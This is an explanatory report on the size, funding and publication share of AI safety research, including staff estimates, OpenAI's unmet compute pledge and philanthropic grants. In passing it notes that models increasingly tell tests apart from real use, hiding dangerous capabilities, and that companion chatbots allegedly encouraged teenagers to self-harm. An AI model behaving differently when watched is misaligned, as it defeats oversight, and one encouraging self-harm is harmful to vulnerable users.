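# How large the AI safety research effort is, what it covers, and whether it keeps ahead of harms from deployed AI

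## What counts as AI safety research, and what counts as a harm from deployment?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It ranges from experiments on the inner workings of a model to tests of finished products and proposals for laws. Universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and frontier developers all do this research. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots. At least 700 million people already use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide.

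Most AI research is not safety research. Capability research aims to make systems more powerful or useful, though some of it also improves safety, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Estimates of the safety field's size differ severalfold because people disagree about whether to include such capability research, or work on fairness, privacy and law.

### Where people draw the line

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output by field, uses a deliberately broad definition of AI safety research. It counts research that focuses on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. In practice, this covers any research on making AI safe, secure, fair or explainable, including work on resistance to malicious inputs, unwanted bias, the monitoring of systems in use, and alignment, which means getting a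 system to act on human values and intentions. ETO leaves out general gains in accuracy or efficiency and arguments about what fairness is. It also tends to leave out public policy, on the grounds that a policy paper usually works on other people's incentives to build safe systems rather than on the systems themselves.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined whether researchers study AI products once they are on the market, so their count covers the whole product life cycle. It includes technical and policy research on reducing harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), or on making it more reliable, before or after release. Policy and governance is one of their eight categories, and ethics and bias is another. The restriction to generative AI narrows the count, so a paper on a self-driving car's vision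 system would rarely be included, though it can enter ETO's count.

Frontier developers use a much narrower definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) drew it from the developers' published safety frameworks and the field's research agendas. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against human intentions or values. Under this definition, work on discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions counts separately as AI ethics research, and work on the robustness of narrow systems counts as reliability research. Silva and Oduro criticize the definition but adopted it because it determines which risks trigger action under a company's framework.

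Four hypothetical papers show the effect. The first measures whether a hiring chatbot built on a language model ranks women's applications lower. The second proposes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The third traces how a language model stores facts. The fourth proposes a legal rule requiring developers to let outside auditors examine their models.

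| Invented paper | Broad count | Life-cycle count | Frontier count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a hiring chatbot | Yes | Yes | No (AI ethics research) |
| Jailbreak defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal workings of a language model | Yes, as explainability | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for auditing models | Probably not | Yes | Only if the audits look for dangers such as help with weapons |

Four papers count as safety research under the life-cycle definition, three under the broad one, and two or three under the frontier one. An audit rule aimed at catastrophic misuse meets the frontier definition but probably not ETO's broad one, so the frontier definition is not simply a narrower version of the broad one. Silva and Oduro classify work on social bias as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, so the hiring study could change fields if it were presented as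 a test of a large model's guardrails.

The same disagreement appears when researchers classify real papers. Silva and Oduro compared their screening with a classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who count robustness and uncertainty as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's screening classified 27.3% as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. It agreed with Roytburg and Miller on 81.1% of the papers they classified as ethics. So researchers seem to identify ethics papers fairly consistently and to disagree mostly about what counts as safety.

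Part of the explanation is that the field is young, has no authoritative journal, and has no single category in the leading research repositories, as ETO points out. But people also disagree about what should count as safety research. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the standpoint of system safety, argues that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. A chatbot that writes fraudulent emails without error every time it is asked is reliable but not safe. Strauss and colleagues count reliability work anyway. Silva and Oduro treat it separately so that generic gains in reliability are not mistaken for progress on safety. They also object on political grounds that whoever sets the scope decides whose injury counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Better cataloguing of papers will not settle that objection, and a figure for the size of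 the field is hard to interpret without the definition behind it.

None of these teams read every paper. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, labelled a sample of articles by hand under ETO's definition, and ETO built a classifier to imitate their judgement. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Strauss and colleagues filtered papers by keyword and had an OpenAI language model check the candidates. Silva and Oduro had language models do all the sorting, and people reviewed a sample of disputed cases. The last two teams worked from titles and abstracts, so their counts can miss studies whose abstracts don't mention a safety purpose.

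### Research before and after deployment

An AI system is deployed when it is put to use by the public, by customers or inside the company that built it. Pre-deployment research studies a model in the laboratory, before or apart from its use, while post-deployment research studies a system in use, through usage logs, users, audits or incidents. In the hiring chatbot example, a team that feeds a thousand made-up CVs to the underlying language model in a laboratory is doing pre-deployment research, even if the chatbot is already on sale. A team that examines the chatbot's recommendations for real applicants at a firm is doing post-deployment research.

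Strauss and colleagues give several reasons why a laboratory result may not hold in deployment. A model's output varies with the prompt and the context. Products add search tools, filters and other software that a laboratory test may leave out. And a business that uses the model through an API, an interface for building it into other software, may not get the safeguards of the developer's own app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. One cause is that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

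A safeguard can be studied at a different stage from the one at which it operates. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards into those used in model training, product deployment and post-deployment monitoring. A filter that blocks harmful output operates at the product stage, while a watermark that identifies AI-generated text operates after release. A paper that tests either of them on a standard set of questions in the laboratory is still pre-deployment research.

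Use inside the company counts as deployment because a system can have consequences before its public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, starts from the expectation that frontier developers will use their most advanced future systems in-house first. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff may run such a system in a different configuration from the public version, with privileged access and on high-stakes tasks. Outsiders see little of this. When a public product visibly misbehaves, the company often improves it, but there is no such public signal from internal use, and most legal duties begin only with external release. Any public record of harms from deployed AI therefore has a gap in its coverage of the newest systems, which are used internally first.

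### Kinds of harm

A deployment harm is damage to people, property or institutions that an AI system causes while in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the same grouping works for harms that have already happened.

Malicious use means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Everyday examples are scam messages and fake intimate images of real people. A severe example would be a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Scams and fake images are well documented, though nobody has systematic data on how common they are. The weapons case is a possibility that several developers could not rule out when they tested new models in 2025.

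A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or the user intended. An ordinary example is a chatbot that invents a fact or writes faulty code. A severe example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and their co-authors judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though those capabilities were improving.

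Systemic harms come from the way that wide use changes behaviour, organisations or society. Nobody has to misuse the system, and it does not have to fail. An everyday example is the office worker who leans on an AI tool and stops checking what it produces. A severe one would be automation that cuts employment and wages across an economy, which some economists expect and others do not. (The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning, tied to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.)

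Some harms fit this scheme badly. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 one, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Discrimination by deployed systems still harms people, and it can be classed as a malfunction if we assume, as ETO explicitly does, that designers do not intend illegal discrimination unless there is evidence that they do. Products that work as their makers intended are harder to place. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits against Character.ai, a company that offers companion chatbots, over bots that allegedly were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The teenagers were not malicious users, and if the plaintiffs are right about the design, the bots' addictiveness was not a malfunction. "Systemic" is probably the closest category, since the report covers companion apps there, though the term does not describe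 an injury to one child well.

### Incidents and hazards

In the loose sense, an incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits the term to events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is called a hazard. The OECD defined these terms because regulators in different countries need a common vocabulary to learn from each other's failures, according to *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article that accompanied the paper.

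If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a pharmacist catches the error, the event is a hazard. If the patient takes that dose and falls ill, it is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident. Perset and Aranda reserve "disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

A count that uses the loose definition will be higher than one that uses the OECD's, even for the same events. The OECD's incidents also need not involve deployment, because a developer may infringe copyright by training a model on other people's work before anyone uses the model. But a list of incidents will tend to miss slow systemic harms. The OECD wording allows for a "series of events", but a gradual fall in the hiring of junior writers, for example, has no date and no single system behind it.

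### People, money and papers

Researchers can be counted by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so a group with two full-time and four half-time researchers has a headcount of six but an FTE count of four. Neither count is enough to work out the group's cost, because a budget also pays for computing and offices, and the same sum buys fewer people where salaries are high.

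Paper counts measure published output, and they depend on how researchers divide credit among institutions. Strauss and colleagues give each institution a share of a paper in proportion to its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. This method reduces their 1,178 safety and reliability papers to 693, because the remaining credit goes to co-authors outside the eleven companies and universities in the study.

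The number of safety researchers also can't be reliably estimated from the number of papers. One researcher may co-author ten papers in a year, while another spends the year on a safety test that the company never publishes but that still adds to its headcount and budget. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. A developer could therefore publish fewer papers while its safety staff grows.

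## How many people work on AI safety, and who pays them?

A common starting point for the size of the field is a count that Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, posted in September 2025. He estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety: 620 on technical research and 489 on non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier he had arrived at about 400, of which 300 were technical. (A second version of the 2025 post has 604 and 500, which hardly changes the total.)

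His definition is close to the one used for the frontier count. He looked for organisations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The non-technical list is looser. It includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on the effects of AI already in use, and the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI Act.

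### How reliable is the count?

McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a language model tool that searches the web and writes up the results. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data with him. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Where only some of the staff worked on safety, he also guessed the fraction.

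The technical list has 70 entries. The largest include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models (50 FTEs); Anthropic (40); METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do (31); Google DeepMind (30); and Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models (29). More than half of the entries have five people or fewer, and a few are single researchers. Across both lists, about 110 people work for frontier developers and about 135 for British, European and American government bodies. The rest, nearly four-fifths of the total, are at universities, non-profits and smaller companies.

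McAleese also estimated the size of the field for every year since 2010 and fitted a curve to the results. On this curve, technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. But he assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the year of its founding, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 safety researchers to the total for 2010. This makes the early estimates too high, so the true growth rate is probably above 21%. One reader who was around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then doing this kind of research, against about 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth from 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 620 in 2025 works out to 27% a year, but his second search was wider, so some of the "new" people were already working in 2022 at organisations he hadn't listed.

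The same problem affects the comparison with his old forecast. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the new count was 28% higher. The field may have grown faster than he expected, but another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had also gone up, with the figure for 2016 rising from under 50 to over 100. The reader argued that if each new count includes people the last one missed, the true number is probably 50 to 100% higher than the current count, or roughly 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs. The revisions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because part of the increase comes from the assumption about constant staff and not from newly found people.

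A more basic objection came from an academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. That leaves out a professor who spends all her time on safety in an ordinary computer science department but doesn't use the label. It also leaves out the safety work of a researcher who divides the week between alignment methods and general benchmarks. McAleese accepted the point, which is important because most safety papers now come from outside the dedicated organisations. The academic also said that the count gave his own centre 10 technical FTEs, while his estimate was about 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has only one clearly Chinese entry, a 10-person group at Peking University.

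Other errors inflate the count. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research events, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and McAleese confirmed this was a mistake. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs belonged in a count focused on the risks of highly capable AI. Correcting both entries would remove about 60 people at most. The academics missing from the count very likely outnumber those 60, so 1,100 is better treated as a minimum for late 2025 than as a central estimate.

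By June 2026 McAleese had not posted a newer count. In May, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), by lukeprog, extrapolated McAleese's earlier count to about 1,400 FTEs, which implies growth of around 40% a year. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, replied that even 1,400 was probably too low, because McAleese had undercounted company staff and missed academics. The commenter's estimate is not independent evidence of growth in 2026, since it is based on McAleese's list.

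### Safety staff at the frontier developers

McAleese's technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85 at three of the richest employers in the field. Readers found this surprisingly low, and one thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, that those three companies and xAI had 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees.

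The full column, which Mint reprinted, explains how Olson got the number. When the companies declined to give her staff figures, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. That could mean aligning models with human values, securing them, or keeping them from sending users into psychosis. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely, considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. These participants are often outsiders, so it is hard to see how they fit in a count of full-time staff. But the search would miss employees who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety, and Olson acknowledges that it probably left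 out some relevant people.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 people, said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure "materially understates" how many employees work on reducing risks. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing. xAI did not reply. Anthropic has a point, because an engineer who trains a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety work inside a product team. But these companies have an interest in a higher figure and could settle the matter by publishing their own, so their unsupported claim that 373 is too low is weak evidence.

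Glass.ai's count of 373 is more than four times McAleese's 85, probably more because of how each defined safety work than because of other differences between the counts. McAleese worked mainly from published research agendas and output, and counted teams that did technical safety or interpretability research full time. Someone who builds filters to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm would probably be missing from his list but included in Glass.ai's. Glass.ai also covered a fourth company, xAI, for which the column gives no separate figure, and its count came six months later, after the companies had had more time to hire. The 85 also leaves out policy staff, whom McAleese lists separately, with 10 FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, the one company for which both figures are public, Glass.ai's count is about three times McAleese's, at 119 against 40.

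Replacing McAleese's figures for those companies with Glass.ai's number raises the field's total from about 1,110 to about 1,380, and the frontier developers' share from a tenth to more than a quarter. This is only a rough check because it mixes two definitions, but it suggests that the dispute over company staff affects estimates of who employs safety researchers more than estimates of the field's size.

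Olson's figures don't quite support her claim that the investment in safety roles is a rounding error next to the money that goes into making the systems more powerful. The 373 people are about 3.4% of all employees, and many of the other employees work on neither safety nor capability research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that over about a year, sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of open jobs at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Hiring salespeople lowers the percentage of staff who work on safety, even if the number of safety staff stays the same. Comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of capability researchers would be more useful, but the companies have not released those figures.

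Staff numbers are also a poor guide to results. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a DeepMind workforce of about 4,000, did most of the company's protein research that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. She uses the example to show how much publicity a small humanitarian project can attract, but it also shows how much a small team can achieve when the company gives it what it needs.

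### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A safety team needs computing power as well as staff. Experiments on large models use the same scarce chips that a company needs to train new models and serve its customers, so a fully staffed team can still be unable to do its work.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team got a far smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget, and management routinely refused its requests for extra chips. It published some research,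 including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman. Another said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

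The promise was also vague. The words "secured to date" tied it to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. One source said nobody told the team how the 20% would be spread over the four years. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation based on internal documents, the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI fell short of even the 5% reading. Only the last reading allows for such a small start, but it left most of the computing power for the fourth year, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before then.

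More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight who had gone by August, including co-founder John Schulman. These departures probably help explain why McAleese counted only 15 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI a year later. A change in the kind of work may also help explain it. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put much more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical approaches to future ones. Staff who run such tests count as safety researchers under the life-cycle definition, but someone who starts from published research agendas could easily miss them.

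Promising a percentage of computing power is sensible because, unlike a fixed number of staff, it can grow with the company. But outsiders can check the promise only if the company says what total the percentage applies to, when it is due, and how much the team has received so far. OpenAI's promise specified the total and a four-year period, but included no schedule or reporting.

### Grants and public money

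Outside the companies, much of the field depends on philanthropy, and the dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

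Grantees may spend these commitments over several years. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. That grant is nearly as large as everything the funder committed to this area in 2024, but it will take time to produce researchers and results. The funder also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood's grant averages over $35 million a year, and McAleese put the organisation at 10 FTEs in 2025, so either it is about to become far larger or it will spend much of the money on other things. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, so a threefold rise in funding is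 no reason to expect three times as many researchers.

These sums are easy to confuse with others of similar size. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. The $351 million for AI safety was about a third of that total. In May 2026, lukeprog, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote of roughly $1 billion in AI grants for the year. That figure covers only money from Good Ventures, and it includes grants for governance as well as technical work.

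Other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 by its own account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave an estimated $35 million that year, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave an estimated $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, had a $10 million programme. Together with Coefficient Giving's $351 million, this comes to nearly $490 million, though it may count some money twice because funders sometimes give through each other. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year. The 2025 total is within that range, and even if the true figure were $600 million, Coefficient Giving would have supplied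 more than half of it. The range looks too low for 2026, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to give more than $600 million.

Very few people decide where this money goes. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. According to lukeprog, who was advertising jobs at the time, the shortage of grantmakers is now the bottleneck, and hiring one fewer usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. If so, it is odd that a funder with money to spare needs more staff before it can pay them.

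lukeprog answered that some of those organisations want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some would spend the extra money on work that is worthwhile but below its standard, and others are waiting for someone to review their request. He added that new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders for it, which is slower than judging applications. Another commenter calculated that there was already one grantmaker for about every 28 people in the field and doubted that it needed more. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker in the same discussion thought the ratio should instead count the people who could work on safety if somebody funded them. That seems right in principle, but nobody in the discussion had an estimate of that number. Both sides seem to agree that Coefficient Giving has more money than it can currently place at its own standard. This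 is a change for a field that could once safely be called "underfunded", and lukeprog expects much more money to follow over the next several years.

Governments mostly support safety research by employing people. McAleese lists 50 technical and 25 governance FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some governments also give grants. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million fund at the UK institute for outside researchers, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000. The whole fund is smaller than the $10 million that Coefficient Giving recently approved to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. But the fund is only one of the UK institute's programmes, so its size is a poor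 guide to the institute's total budget.

Comparing safety grants with the technology industry's total spending on AI gives a dramatic ratio that does not mean much, because much of the industry's spending buys chips and data centres that serve customers, and the grants exclude what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams. A fair comparison would be between safety research and capability research within the same company, counting salaries and computing power for both. OpenAI's 20% promise came closest to providing such a comparison.

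### Why China has little independent funding

China has wealthy people and capable researchers, but almost no private money for independent AI safety organisations. ChinaTalk attributes this mainly to China's charity rules. A 2016 law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private donors to help pay for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, not to build organisations with their own agendas.

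The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, separately restricts foreign funding. A foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under a system overseen by the public security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80 to 90% from Chinese sources in the years after it. Coefficient Giving therefore could not fund a Chinese counterpart to Redwood Research simply by offering it a grant, even if the Chinese government shared Coefficient Giving's concerns about AI.

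Domestic donors have not filled the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American ones received $557 billion, around 27 times as much. Differences in wealth explain only part of this, since American billionaires own less than four times as much as Chinese ones by Forbes's count. Distrust after a series of charity scandals has also reduced giving in China. Companies supplied 77% of the Chinese donations, compared with 7% in the United States, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. A donor who wanted to support AI safety in China could perhaps do so through a university, since about 10% of donations went to scientific research. The rules seem to hinder independent organisations more than the research itself.

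So the Chinese state pays for much of the work, which happens inside institutions with other priorities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains its own models, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a large government think tank. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops a family of language models. According to ChinaTalk, it accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research kept by Concordia AI, a consultancy. None of the three is in McAleese's lists. He looked for safety organisations, which works badly in China because most safety researchers there work inside general AI institutes.

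The lists do include the China AI Safety and Development Association, with 10 FTEs. It was launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But ChinaTalk reports that it started without its own budget or staff and is a network of people employed at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and similar places. The 10 FTEs are therefore probably people whom a full tally of Chinese researchers would count under their actual employers. Independent groups tend to have few staff or disclose little about their finances, and a graduate in Beijing who wants to work on AI safety full time has few places to apply. In ChinaTalk's view, this lack of paid work holds Chinese safety research back more than any lack of concern about the risks.

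## How much published AI research is about safety, and what does it study?

Papers are easier to count than researchers, and they show what researchers work on as well as how much they produce. Recent counts put safety at 2% to 8% of AI papers. The counts cover different kinds of paper in different years, so they don't contradict each other.

### Safety's share of AI papers

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the largest count, using ETO's broad definition: about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or around 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312%, with an especially big jump in 2023, but AI research as a whole was growing too. The count covers public research with an English title or abstract, so it misses work that appeared only in Chinese or that companies kept internal.

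To build its classifier, ETO wrote simple rules, mostly keywords, for guessing whether an article was about safety. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, it kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article, used them to roughly label a large training set, and trained the classifier on that set. Because the 74% applies only to the rules, it can't be used to work out how many of the 45,000 articles the classifier included by mistake. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gives an idea of what the count includes, with notable clusters including data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), gender bias, explainable machine learning and algorithmic fairness.

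ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all. Safety's share would then be just under 3%.

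However, the rise from 2% to nearly 3% may not be real, because ETO improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two editions, which makes them unsafe to compare. In the older edition, Americans contributed to 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer edition covers 2024 instead of 2018, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American total should have risen. It fell to 11,829, probably because of the change in records.

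A narrower count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which tracks all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: frontier safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

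Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They covered a wider set of venues: four machine learning conferences, three on natural language processing and three on ethics and society. They used the frontier definition and sorted the papers in two stages. A first model screened every paper and kept borderline ones as candidates. A second model then checked the candidates more closely and removed those that treated safety or ethics as a side note. It kept 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates.

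| Year | Safety papers at three machine learning conferences | Safety papers at ten venues |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not covered |

The tracker's 25-fold rise in share means little because it starts from only nine papers. The growth after 2023 is more informative. The share nearly tripled in a year, then doubled by 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but this probably does not distort it much because the three conferences have had similar shares.

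In 2025 safety also passed AI ethics research, which had stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout. Across all ten venues, safety led by only 69 papers (1,282 to 1,213), so few that classification errors could reverse the result. At the seven technical conferences, its lead was much larger (1,255 to 836). Silva and Oduro count privacy-preserving machine learning as ethics, and privacy accounts for almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML. Under a narrower definition of ethics, safety would have led by more and might have moved ahead earlier.

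### Why 2% and 8% are compatible

ETO's 2% and the tracker's 8.3% are based on different definitions of safety, different sets of papers, and different years. ETO's definition includes fairness and the reliability of narrow systems, which should make its share higher. But its 2% is a share of AI papers on everything from medical imaging to robotics, while the tracker's 8.3% is a share of papers at three conferences where language models get a lot of attention.

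The gap between the two shares comes more from the years covered than from the definitions. From 2019 to 2023, nearly the same period as ETO's, the tracker's narrow count found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9%, which is below ETO's 2%. The tracker's share passed 2% only because of growth since then. The definitions do produce very different totals, since ETO counted about 45,000 articles over almost the same years, some 200 times as many as the tracker.

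Strauss and colleagues found a still higher share. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI they collected, 1,178 (12%) met the life-cycle definition. Counting only generative AI papers raises the share considerably, because it leaves papers on topics such as forecasting and robot arms out of the total.

The 8% figure is the better guide to how much attention leading machine learning researchers now give frontier safety. It is not a share of all AI research or of anyone's budget.

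### How well do language models sort papers?

Both conference counts use language models to classify papers from their abstracts, so the counts depend on the models' accuracy. Silva and Oduro checked their model by giving the same instructions to Gemma 4, a model from a different family, on samples of several hundred papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to include a paper as ethics or safety research.

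That number flatters them a little. When most papers belong in the "drop" pile, two models that sorted at random would still agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each model kept about 12% of papers, so two models sorting at random at that rate would agree on about 78% of them. The kappa for the first stage was 0.89, which is very good on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

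The second stage was less reliable. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, as it did here, and Gwet's AC1, which handles this better, was 0.79. Still, this is the weakest step in the method, and the yearly totals depend on it. The models agreed more on which group of subfields a paper belonged to (kappa 0.83), so the broad division by topic is probably more reliable than the totals.

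One of the researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed and made 131 judgements. She agreed with the study's labels in 96 (73%). For the first stage, though, she preferred the second model's answer in 18 of 30 cases. All 18 were papers that the study had wrongly kept, such as work on statistical bias, and the second stage was meant to remove such papers.

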